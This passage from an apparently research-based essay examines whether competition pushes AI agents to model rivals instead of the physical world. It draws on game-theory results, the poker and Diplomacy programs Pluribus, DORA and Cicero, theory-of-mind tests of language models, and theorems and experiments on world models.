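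| Level 4 against level 3 | the faster learner wins | no advantage |

Level 3 gains so little because its level-2 opponent keeps switching strategies, which makes it hard to predict however deeply the level-3 player reasons. Both players start by counting, move up to level 1 when they find that its predictions work, and then move up to level 2. All the level-2 player's predictions then fail, because it has no model of an opponent that reasons as deeply as it does. It loses confidence and drifts back toward counting. The level-3 player responds by playing at level 1, but the level-2 player recognizes this and changes strategy again.

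The pattern was similar in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, so adding moves didn't solve the problem. De Weerd and colleagues also found that in simple games, remembering more of an opponent's past behavior seems to help more than modeling its mind. In Limited Bidding, where players have to plan ahead, modeling the opponent's mind had benefits beyond those of memory.

Returns also diminish above level 2 in games that no player has to lose. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, simulated agents that trade with each other. Level 1 theory of mind helped the agents make better trades, and level 2 helped further because they could allow for competing offers.

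The same pattern appears when agents try to influence an opponent's learning. Foerster and colleagues built a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, switching from ordinary learning to LOLA raised an agent's average payoff by 0.71 per round, but moving on to second-order LOLA lowered it by 0.18. Against a LOLA agent, the first switch raised the payoff by 0.50 and the second lowered it by 0.13.

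Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, reach a different result for pure competition. They simulated agents from level 0 to level 4 in repeated matching pennies and let the more successful types spread through a population. Deeper agents beat shallower ones at every level, and level 4 eventually took over the population. However, an agent's advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew.

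In a cooperative game, where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, the population settled on a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Level-1 agents did best with partners who reasoned more deeply than they did, but going beyond level 2 brought no benefit. When the agents played both games, levels 1 and 2 came to dominate once cooperation was common enough, and longer games lowered that threshold. Devaine and colleagues did not penalize deeper thinking, so the limit comes from the games themselves.

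The two simulations gave different results on whether level 4 beats level 3 in competition, probably more because of how the agents learn than how long they play. Devaine and colleagues' agents track how uncertain they are about an opponent, while de Weerd and colleagues' agents make a single prediction at each level. Devaine's agents also played up to 512 rounds, which gives deep agents more time to identify their opponents, but de Weerd and colleagues saw much the same pattern after 100 games of rock-paper-scissors as after 20.

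### Whether the race continues

Level 4 was the deepest type that Devaine and colleagues included, so their simulation can't show where a purely competitive race would end. It also lets any reliable advantage spread, however small, but small advantages may not be worth having once agents lose points for the computation that deeper modeling requires. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent considers ten models per level and loses 0.001 points per round for each POMDP it solves. It would then lose about 0.01 points per round at level 1, 0.1 at level 2 and 1 at level 3. A matching-pennies player that goes from breaking even to winning every round gains only 1 point per round, so at level 3 the gain could at best cancel the loss.

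A trained network might avoid much of this computation by learning a shortcut, as ToMnet did for simpler predictions. But a shortcut is only useful if the extra depth improves results, and in most of these experiments it improved them little beyond level 2. Competing agents will therefore probably stop adding levels of recursion after a few, especially where they also gain from cooperating.

That would limit one route to displacement. A grain trader that already reasons at level 2 has little to gain from level 3, so if its weather forecasts are still poor, training should improve those more than its reasoning about other traders. This holds only if the trader's profit depends on the weather.

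Agents can also keep getting better at modeling each other without adding levels of recursion. When level 3 and level 4 agents played rock-paper-scissors, the faster learner won, so speed had come to matter more than depth. In repeated rounds of attack and defense in Go, new adversaries kept beating KataGo with variations on the same trick. Agents may keep competing to recognize more kinds of opponents, adapt to them sooner and influence what they learn. This could take up training effort long after deeper recursion stops helping.

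## When an agent can do well without modeling its opponent

In matching pennies, a player that uses the equilibrium strategy, choosing heads or tails with equal probability, breaks even on average whatever its opponent does. Many games that are more complicated also have a strategy that protects a player without requiring it to predict its opponent. If AI agents mostly face situations like these, they could succeed without putting much effort into modeling their rivals.

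### The minimax guarantee

In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has a strategy that holds any opponent to v. In symbols,

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

where x and y are the players' strategies, which may include random choices, and u is the first player's average payoff. On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent responds in the most damaging way. On the right, the second player commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player with an equilibrium strategy loses nothing if its opponent knows that strategy, provided that the outcome of each random choice stays hidden.

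In matching pennies, if the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, the matcher earns an average of (2p−1)(2q−1) points per round. At p = 0.5 this is 0 for any q. Against a mismatcher that plays heads 70% of the time, a matcher that always plays heads would earn an average of 0.4 points per round, which a matcher that stays at p = 0.5 gives up. But if the mismatcher notices and switches to tails, the matcher that always plays heads loses one point per round. A matcher that compromises at p = 0.6 would earn an average of 0.08 against this mismatcher and lose an average of at most 0.2 against any other.

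The safe strategy depends on the payoffs, not on who the opponent is. Suppose that matching on heads wins 2 points instead of 1. A matcher that plays heads with probability p then earns an average of 3p−1 points when the opponent plays heads and 1−2p when the opponent plays tails. These are equal at p = 0.4, which guarantees an average of 0.2 points per round. A matcher that wrongly believes the prize is still 1 point will play heads half the time, and its guaranteed average drops to 0.

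An equilibrium player therefore still has to understand the game, and outside board games this can include the physical world. The grain trader's payoffs depend on the harvest, so a bad forecast could undermine a strategy that rivals could not otherwise exploit.

A player can play safe and still do better than tie. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, point out that in more complex games an equilibrium player wins on average when its opponent makes mistakes. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, a player that chose equally among rock, paper and scissors would gain a point every time its opponent tried the fourth move, even if it never noticed the habit.

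### Poker without reading the other players

Poker is a good test of this approach because players hide their cards and can profit from each other's habits. In 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It approximated an equilibrium strategy instead of looking for weaknesses in its opponents. Their later program, Pluribus, uses similar methods to play the six-player game.

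Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. After each simulated hand, the training program goes through one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done, which is possible because it has every copy's strategy. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called the regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

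Suppose a player calls a bet and loses $200, when folding would have lost $50 and raising would have won $100. The regret is $150 for folding and $300 for raising. Under the simplest version of the rule, if these are the only regrets so far, the player will next raise two thirds of the time and fold one third. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over all of training approaches an equilibrium. Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server. Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the server would have cost about $144.

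During a game, Pluribus improves this strategy by looking ahead. It considers that each player might continue in one of four ways: with the basic strategy, or with a version that folds, calls or raises more often. Before acting, it also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give its cards away. It reasons about what players might do, but not about how any particular player tends to play. Because it doesn't remember earlier hands, it treats a reckless opponent and a cautious one alike.

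Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study Pluribus's habits. Pluribus did not adjust to its opponents' habits, but it still won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the game), with a standard error of 25. When single professionals faced five copies of Pluribus, the copies won an average of 32, with a standard error of 15. Neither result is likely to be luck, though the margins are uncertain.

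The minimax guarantee doesn't cover this six-player game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes a different equilibrium and takes its own place in it, two players could end up side by side. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, any two equilibrium strategies form an equilibrium together. With more players, opponents can also hurt one player by helping each other. Pluribus's success is therefore an experimental result and may not extend to other games.

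### Diplomacy and the need for shared conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies even though only one can win outright. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

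*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. It tested DORA against top human players only in a two-player version of the game, which is zero-sum and so has a minimax guarantee. In the seven-player game, DORA's opponents were other programs, including SearchBot, which had learned from human games. A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested DORA against people in the seven-player game, in a tournament with three other agents and 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people.

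| Game | DORA's average score | Score if all were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, against top humans | 87% | 50% |
| Seven players, against six copies of SearchBot | 11% | 14.3% |
| Seven players, against six copies of DORA from another training run | 3% to 8% | 14.3% |
| Seven players, against six people | 13% | 14.3% |

DORA beat the best humans in the two-player game, but in the seven-player tournament it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its score of 13% has a standard error of 3 points, so it may have been about as good as the average participant. But a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply bad at the seven-player game.

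The likely explanation is that DORA had learned conventions that its opponents didn't share. Suppose that two allies can capture a region only if one attacks and the other supports the attack, and either can take either role. Self-play will settle on one arrangement, but it provides no information about which one people use. This is why two DORA agents from separate training runs did even worse with each other than DORA did with SearchBot. More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because the agent has already found a good equilibrium, but its partners are playing a different one.

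For the 2022 tournament, the researchers trained an agent called Diplodocus by a form of self-play that keeps it close to human behavior. A program first learns from game records how likely people are to choose each action a. This probability is τ(a). Training then assumes that each player chooses an action with probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected score and λ sets how closely the player follows human habits. Suppose that people attack 80% of the time and hold their position 20% of the time, although holding is worth 0.1 more. At λ = 1, the predicted probability of holding is 22%, at λ = 0.1 it is 40%, and at λ = 0.01 it is almost 100%. Diplodocus assumes that other players have a range of λ values but mostly uses a very low one itself. It can therefore expect human habits from its partners without copying their mistakes.

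One version of Diplodocus came first in the tournament with an average score of 27%, and another came third with 26%. An agent trained only to respond as well as possible to imitated humans scored 23% and came sixth. With 50 games each, the differences between these three are within the margin of error, but all of them did much better than DORA.

The full game also requires players to negotiate. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which combines a language model with the same kind of planning. Self-play from scratch would not teach an agent English, so Cicero learned to write messages from the records of about 40,000 human games. It also predicts each player's next move from the board and the conversation so far. In one example, Cicero proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England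 would retreat and moved its own fleet away. When England refused, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, and attacked first.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people and averaged a score of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It predicts another player's moves from what people usually do after a similar conversation and whether that player would gain by doing something else. It doesn't predict how its messages will affect a relationship over a whole game, or explicitly judge whether a message is a lie. So human-level negotiation in this game needed only fairly shallow social modeling, without the many levels of recursion that an agent could in principle use.

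Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may have been enough for six-player poker because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. If so, the number of players matters less than whether an agent needs help from others whose conventions it doesn't know.

### Separating general strength from good matchups

An agent can win because it is stronger than most opponents or because its style suits a particular one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) separates the two. It measures each pairing by a margin, such as the probability of winning minus one half. An agent's general strength is its average margin over the whole population, counting its margin against itself as 0. The difference between two agents' strengths is the part of their margin that general strength explains. The rest is the cyclic part, in which each agent's advantages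 over some opponents exactly cancel its disadvantages against others.

Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C 60% of the time. The margins are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A's strength is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.2, B's is 0 and C's is −0.2.

| Pairing | Actual margin | Explained by strength | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
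| A against C | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3. The squares of the actual margins add up to 0.51 and those of the cyclic parts to 0.27, so the cycle accounts for about 53% of the total, which a simple ranking of A, B and C would leave out.

In a game without cycles, the strategy that does best against one opponent does best against all of them, so an agent gains nothing from knowing which opponent it faces. The cyclic part of a game gives an agent a reason to find out, but it doesn't measure how well agents model each other. This is because an agent that quickly recognizes and adapts to every opponent would be strong in general, and an agent can do well against a particular opponent by accident.

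The split also depends on which strategies are in the population and how common each one is. If two more copies of C join the example, A's strength falls to 0.16 and B's rises to 0.2, so B ranks above A even though A always beats B. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same method to preferences in language-model training, proves that for a given set of strategies there is only one such split when every strategy counts equally.

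The Elo system, which rates chess players by their wins and losses, has a similar problem. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when matchups don't fit a single scale of strength, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. An AI agent's rating could therefore rise without the agent changing, because it faces more opponents that suit it.

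### How cycles change with skill

If matchups matter less among stronger players, capable agents will have less reason to study particular opponents. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that matchups do matter less among stronger players in the games people play for enjoyment. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies beat each other in cycles. The top narrows at both ends because few strategies are excellent and few lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles of play have different strengths and weaknesses.

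The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Players following these strategies use their early moves to signal which strategy they are using, then win or lose on purpose according to a shared table. No sensible player would do this, so the proof is weak evidence about the matchups that players actually meet.

To test the idea on more ordinary play, the researchers sampled strategies in nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and a tiny version of Go. For most games, they used search programs that looked ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They found an equilibrium among the sampled strategies, set aside the strategies it used as one group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means players have to mix many strategies to be safe at that level. The groups were largest at middle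 skill levels and shrank toward the top and bottom.

Blotto, in which two players divide limited forces among several battlefields, was an exception. Its groups kept growing with skill, because any fixed division of forces can be beaten and a good player has to randomize over more and more divisions.

Later tests used human games. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, drew on more than a billion online chess games and again found the most cycles at middling ratings, between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are. Sanjaya and colleagues think cycles make it hard for players to improve beyond this level, but the overlap alone doesn't establish that. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

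These results suggest that in many games, studying particular opponents helps less at the highest skill levels, but opponents trained to exploit one agent are an exception. The superhuman program KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries that researchers trained against KataGo, and those adversaries beat KataGo. Most of the strategies in the spinning-top study came from general search programs, so the study would probably have missed cycles like this one.

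DORA had the same weakness. It beat top humans in two-player Diplomacy, but an agent trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of its games against DORA. The minimax guarantee applies only to exact equilibrium strategies, and a program can play far better than any human without being close to one. So even an agent that ignores everyone else in an open market might need to watch for a rival that has learned its particular flaws.

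### Which real situations are like poker

Brown and Sandholm list auctions, cybersecurity and pricing as practical uses of equilibrium methods. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* adds election campaign advertising and services for business and military clients. Some of these uses fit the poker model better than others.

Cybersecurity is fairly close to a zero-sum game when an attacker gains roughly what a defender loses. The defender can inspect its systems at random, checking the valuable ones more often, and doesn't need to know who will attack. Two candidates who divide their advertising budgets among states are playing something like Blotto. They can also protect themselves by randomizing, but the spinning-top study suggests they would need very many different plans.

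Pricing is a worse fit, because two shops can both earn more if neither cuts its prices, and a strategy that is safe against the worst opponent may miss most of that profit. Supply contracts, coalitions and joint projects are more like the game Diplomacy. An agent in these settings has to learn what its partners expect, and it can't learn that just by getting better at the task itself.

The grain trader faces both kinds of situation. Betting against a single rival on next month's price is a zero-sum game, while arranging storage and shipping depends on partners who have their own ways of doing business. A market with many traders is somewhere in between.

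In the bet, the minimax guarantee gives an agent less reason to shift its modeling from the physical world to its rival. To find a safe strategy, the agent needs accurate payoffs, which for grain depend on the weather. If it can't find a weakness in its rival, it should therefore gain more from a better weather forecast than from studying the rival further. More capable rivals should also make fewer mistakes to exploit, so an increase in a rival's capability can reduce an agent's reason to model it.

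Training may not produce safe strategies, though, because it rewards whatever earns the most against the training opponents. If a developer trains the trader against weak rivals with fixed habits, exploiting them will earn more than playing an equilibrium strategy. Self-play reduces this incentive because the agent's copies can exploit its mistakes.

Self-play is less suitable for cooperation with outsiders. Agents from a single training run can share conventions, as DORA did, without working out what a partner expects. If copies of one model ran an economy, they might need little further social modeling. But if several companies train their agents separately, those agents may have as much trouble working with each other as the two DORA agents did.

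## What language models know about other minds and about the physical world

DORA did badly among people because it had learned nothing about human conventions from self-play. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict human text, which is full of people misleading and misjudging each other and also contains a great deal of physics. They train against other agents only later, if at all. So before asking what competition would change, it helps to know how well they already model minds and the physical world.

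### False-belief stories

The earliest tests used stories that psychologists had written for children. In some, like the one about Sally and Anne, someone moves an object while a character is away. In others, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. The character's belief has to be false, because otherwise a reader could answer correctly by reporting the facts and ignoring her mind.

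Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of story to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks to keep the models from relying on memorized ones.

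Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then showed that small changes could reverse the result. If the bag is transparent, for example, the character can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't fool her. GPT-3.5 often answered the original story correctly and then gave the same answer to the altered one. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) records that this small test turned two of Kosinski's 40 tasks into eight stories in which the character's belief is true. Ullman argued that such failures should still outweigh a good average. That seems right for this purpose, since a model that understands beliefs and one that has learned the usual ending will answer the standard stories the same way.

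Newer models do much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. All four passed the standard Sally and Anne stories, and only Grok-3-mini erred on questions about what one character thinks another believes. The researchers also wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's kinds of change, because the originals might have been in the training data. Each kind of change had two questions, and a score of 1 means a correct answer with correct reasoning.

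| Model | Average over five kinds of change | Average over the other two kinds (transparent container; "on" instead of "in") |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude with reasoning turned off | 0.70 | 0 |

The changes that defeated nearly every model depend on physical details. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is now in plain sight, so Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. (One could object that Adu might glance at the chest first out of habit.)

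De Haan and colleagues think people find this easy because they picture the room, whereas a language model has to work it out from words. The models may instead have recognized a famous story and overlooked the details. Asking them whether Adu could see the flower from the doorway would help distinguish these explanations. A model that answers yes has the physical knowledge but failed to use it. Either way, the models mispredicted a person because they overlooked what was visible in a room, so better physical modeling would have improved social modeling here.

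More reasoning doesn't always help. De Haan and colleagues also compiled results from an earlier benchmark of rephrased Sally and Anne stories. When OpenAI's o3-mini used more reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true ones, so its average stayed at 64%. It had apparently begun to answer as if every story had a mistaken character. The larger o1's accuracy on true beliefs instead rose with effort, from 37% to 49%.

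De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps models find answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. If so, training on mathematics and code has probably raised scores on social tests without any pressure from other agents. The evidence for this is indirect, because Claude with its reasoning turned off is not the same as Claude before that training.

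Formal and social skill might rise together because language models use some of the same internal components for both. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, and found components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same signal appeared in stories about a photograph that no longer matches the scene, which involve no one's beliefs, and in tasks that don't use natural language. The study doesn't rule out that the model also has components specifically for beliefs. But a high score on false-belief stories is weak evidence of a specifically social skill if the same components also handle outdated photographs.

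### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

An opponent adapts to a player's choices, unlike a story, which stays the same whatever the reader answers. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models in a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, which makes the game equivalent to matching pennies. Most conditions consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

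The opponents were six programs. Three were the level-0, level-1 and level-2 learners that Devaine and colleagues designed. The others were a player that favors one place at random, a simple reinforcement learner, and a "win-stay, lose-shift" player that repeats a choice after winning and changes it after losing. For the first three, the researchers could read off exactly what the opponent predicted the model would do and how likely the opponent was to choose each place.

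They needed these numbers because a player can win without knowing them. If a hider has a 55% chance of going left, a seeker that estimates 95% makes the same choice as one that estimates 55%, so you can't tell from their scores which estimate is right.

Larger models didn't play better. Against the level-2 opponent, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters lost an average of 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while a version with 72 billion lost 13.0 and 16.1. Flipping a coin would have broken even on average. Asking a model to predict its opponent before choosing had mixed effects. Against the level-2 opponent, it raised GPT-5.4's score by 9.0 points as hider, with no clear change as seeker. Against the win-stay player, it lowered a mid-sized Qwen2.5's score by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider.

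Training gave equally uneven results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B either with examples of the best choice in recorded games or with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions and the choices that followed from them.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Opponent | Points per match as seeker | Points per match as hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | level 2 | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Examples of good choices | level 2 | +2.3 | −1.2 |
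| Examples of good choices | GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −14.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | level 2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the model won nearly nine rounds in ten against the win-stay player but only broke even with the level-2 learner. As hider, its score against the win-stay player rose from 25.1 to 33.4 between the 100th and 600th training updates, while its score against GPT-5.4 fell from −7.3 to −17.5. Xie and colleagues have no score from just before this training, so they can't measure the model's overall change, but it seems to have learned to exploit one simple habit, much as the adversaries did against KataGo.

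The researchers also trained the model directly to forecast the opponent's probabilities. Always answering 50% would give an average squared error of 0.059. When the model was told the opponent's type and settings, training reduced its error from 0.081 to 0.010. On a fresh set of matches, withholding those details raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the details out of half the training examples cut the error when they were withheld by about a third, compared with the same amount of ordinary training. Forecasts improved for the level-1 and level-2 opponents but got worse for level 0.

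GPT-5.4 was also better at using information than at finding it. Xie and colleagues tested it on 54 decisions from six recorded ten-round matches, not in live games. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers supplied the true belief.

The supplied belief nearly gives away the answer, however. A hider that expects the seeker to look left will probably hide on the right. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can get from a belief to an action, but working out the belief is harder. In a separate test on 24 matches, its belief reports were off by about 16 percentage points (root-mean-square error), compared with 11 points for a constant guess of 50%.

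The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted. The researchers trained a predictor on other matches with these opponents, which gave it an advantage over GPT-5.4. Given the same moves, it forecast the opponent's choices with an average squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 could calculate the forecasts almost perfectly when it had the opponent's exact rules. Its weakness was inferring unknown rules from at most nine rounds of play, which is hard for anyone. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

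### Poker with and without notes

An agent that forgets each encounter can't build a model of a particular rival. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas hold'em against each other for 100 hands per session. The agents could keep notes between hands in half of the 20 sessions. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

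Lin and Hou graded the agents' notes from 0 (nothing about an opponent) to 5 (what the opponent thinks of the agent). Agents typically began with labels such as "aggressive player", moved on to predicting what an opponent would do in a given situation, and often reached level 5 within 20 hands. Strategy advice made little difference to the levels. Agents without notes stayed at level 0 in every session, and Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for agents to model their opponents.

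That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. The grades were based on the notes, and the agents in the other group were forbidden to write any, so they could not score above 0. They might still have formed opinions of their opponents from the hands still in view. At least some of the agents were also instructed to track their opponents, so the behavior was not entirely spontaneous.

The agents' play is better evidence. Agents with notes followed a standard cautious strategy in 67% of their opening decisions, compared with 79% for agents that had the same advice but no notes. But of the 56 agent-written labels that the researchers checked, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance. The agents did tend to give more emphatic labels to opponents who played more unusually.

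There may have been few real differences between the players to find, since they were all copies of one model and most apparent differences would have been luck. Notes might help more in a market where rivals really differ. Pluribus, which keeps no memory of past hands, shows that an agent can play poker very well without this kind of memory. The experiment makes it plausible that giving agents memory increases how much they write and act on theories about each other, but not that the theories are right.

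### Predicting how real people respond

For most practical uses, the important opponents and partners are people. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined how researchers test whether a system can predict a person's response to its actions. They collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and sorted the 106 with a usable test by the question each work's main evaluation answered.

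| Question | Works |
|---|---|
| What does the other agent think or feel now? | 25 |
| Does the system achieve its objective? | 40 |
| What follows an action in recorded data? | 32 |
| How did a person respond to an action that the system or researcher selected? | 9 |

Only two of the last nine also compared an explicit forecast with what the person did. In a 2014 study of an educational game, the program picked the next teaching step at random and a model predicted how the learner would respond. In a 2020 study, people watched a robot succeed or fail at a task, and a model predicted how much they would trust the robot with other tasks. Neither study involved a language model. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met their conditions.

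Records alone can mislead because people choose their actions for reasons. Suppose the grain trader's records show that sellers usually accept after it raises its bid. It may have raised its bid mainly when sellers already seemed ready to agree, so a higher bid might not persuade a reluctant seller. To find out whether it would, a researcher has to decide when to raise the bid independently of how the seller seems, ideally at random.

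Jiang and Wang propose such a test for a negotiating assistant. At a set point in the conversation, the assistant randomly either makes a concession or repeats its offer with a justification. Before the move is chosen, it records the probability that the person will accept in each case. These forecasts must be more accurate than two simpler ones, one based only on the conversation and one based only on each move's average acceptance rate. Otherwise, the assistant might seem to understand a person when it has only learned that people are generally more likely to accept after a concession.

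The audit doesn't show how common the gap is across the field. Jiang and Wang found both qualifying studies only through a targeted search, so there could well be others. But the audit does mean that there is little evidence for faster growth in social modeling when the modeling is of people. A language model that closes more deals each year may be predicting people better, or it may have better arguments and a more appealing manner. Better prediction doesn't guarantee better results either. In the educational game study, predictions improved while the teaching policy chosen with them earned less reward.

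### Why a broadly capable agent needs a model of the world

A theorem by Richens and colleagues gives a reason to expect agents to keep some knowledge of the physical world. It implies that an agent with many different long-term goals needs a world model. The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between two goals that can't both be met.

Suppose an agent manages an irrigation pump that sometimes jams. It must choose between two plans. The first works if the pump starts more than 30 times in the next 50 attempts, and the second works otherwise. A competent agent picks the plan that is more likely to work. By varying the threshold, an observer can find where the agent switches plans. If it switches at about 40, the observer can infer that the pump starts about 80% of the time, even if no part of the agent stores that number explicitly.

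This is evidence against displacement in an agent that must remain broadly capable. If learning about rivals erased what it knew about pumps, it would start to choose the wrong plans. The requirement is fairly strict even for unreliable agents. By the theorem's formula, if an agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one on goals of up to 201 steps, its policy must still contain enough information to estimate the probability of an event with a 50% chance to within 0.1. In Richens and colleagues' experiments, agents that failed completely at some goals still had fairly accurate models if they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model.

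This protection has a gap that could affect the grain trader. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not contain any such model, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely each outcome is. A trader that closes every position immediately and learns only from the resulting profit is close to this case. The theorem also doesn't cover physical skills that an agent's goals don't require. Those skills could decay during training without hurting performance, and a developer would notice only by testing them.

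Richens and colleagues also apply their result to the evolution of intelligence. The goals in their proof are simple choices about where to go, in an environment with no other agents. If a wrong choice can be fatal, an animal has to succeed without practice, and the model it needs for this could later support reasoning about others. They suggest that this could remove the need for theories that attribute the rise of such abilities to social complexity. A physical task can therefore, in principle, produce the groundwork for social skill, though this is not evidence that evolution took that route.

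### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can make accurate predictions and still have a poor understanding of physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

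Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They gave the network a small sample of true forces and trained it briefly to predict the rest. A network that had already learned the law should have needed little training to do this well, but its predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

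This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two papers use different criteria for a world model. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is a good approximation of what happens next, and the orbital network had something close to that. Vafa and colleagues ask whether a model uses the underlying state when it meets a new task. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem in the environment it trained in and still be unable to answer a new kind of physical question.

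A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), traces the failure to the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. At the start of training, its representations of neighboring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones, and it never fully learned which positions were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

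Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. It began to represent Newton's forces only when the researchers also limited it to the most recent positions, because it could no longer rely on continuing a long curve and had to compute how the planet's motion was changing.

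This matters for drift because a serious gap in physical understanding appeared and then closed with no other agent involved. If a trading agent had the same gap, its rivals might not be the cause.

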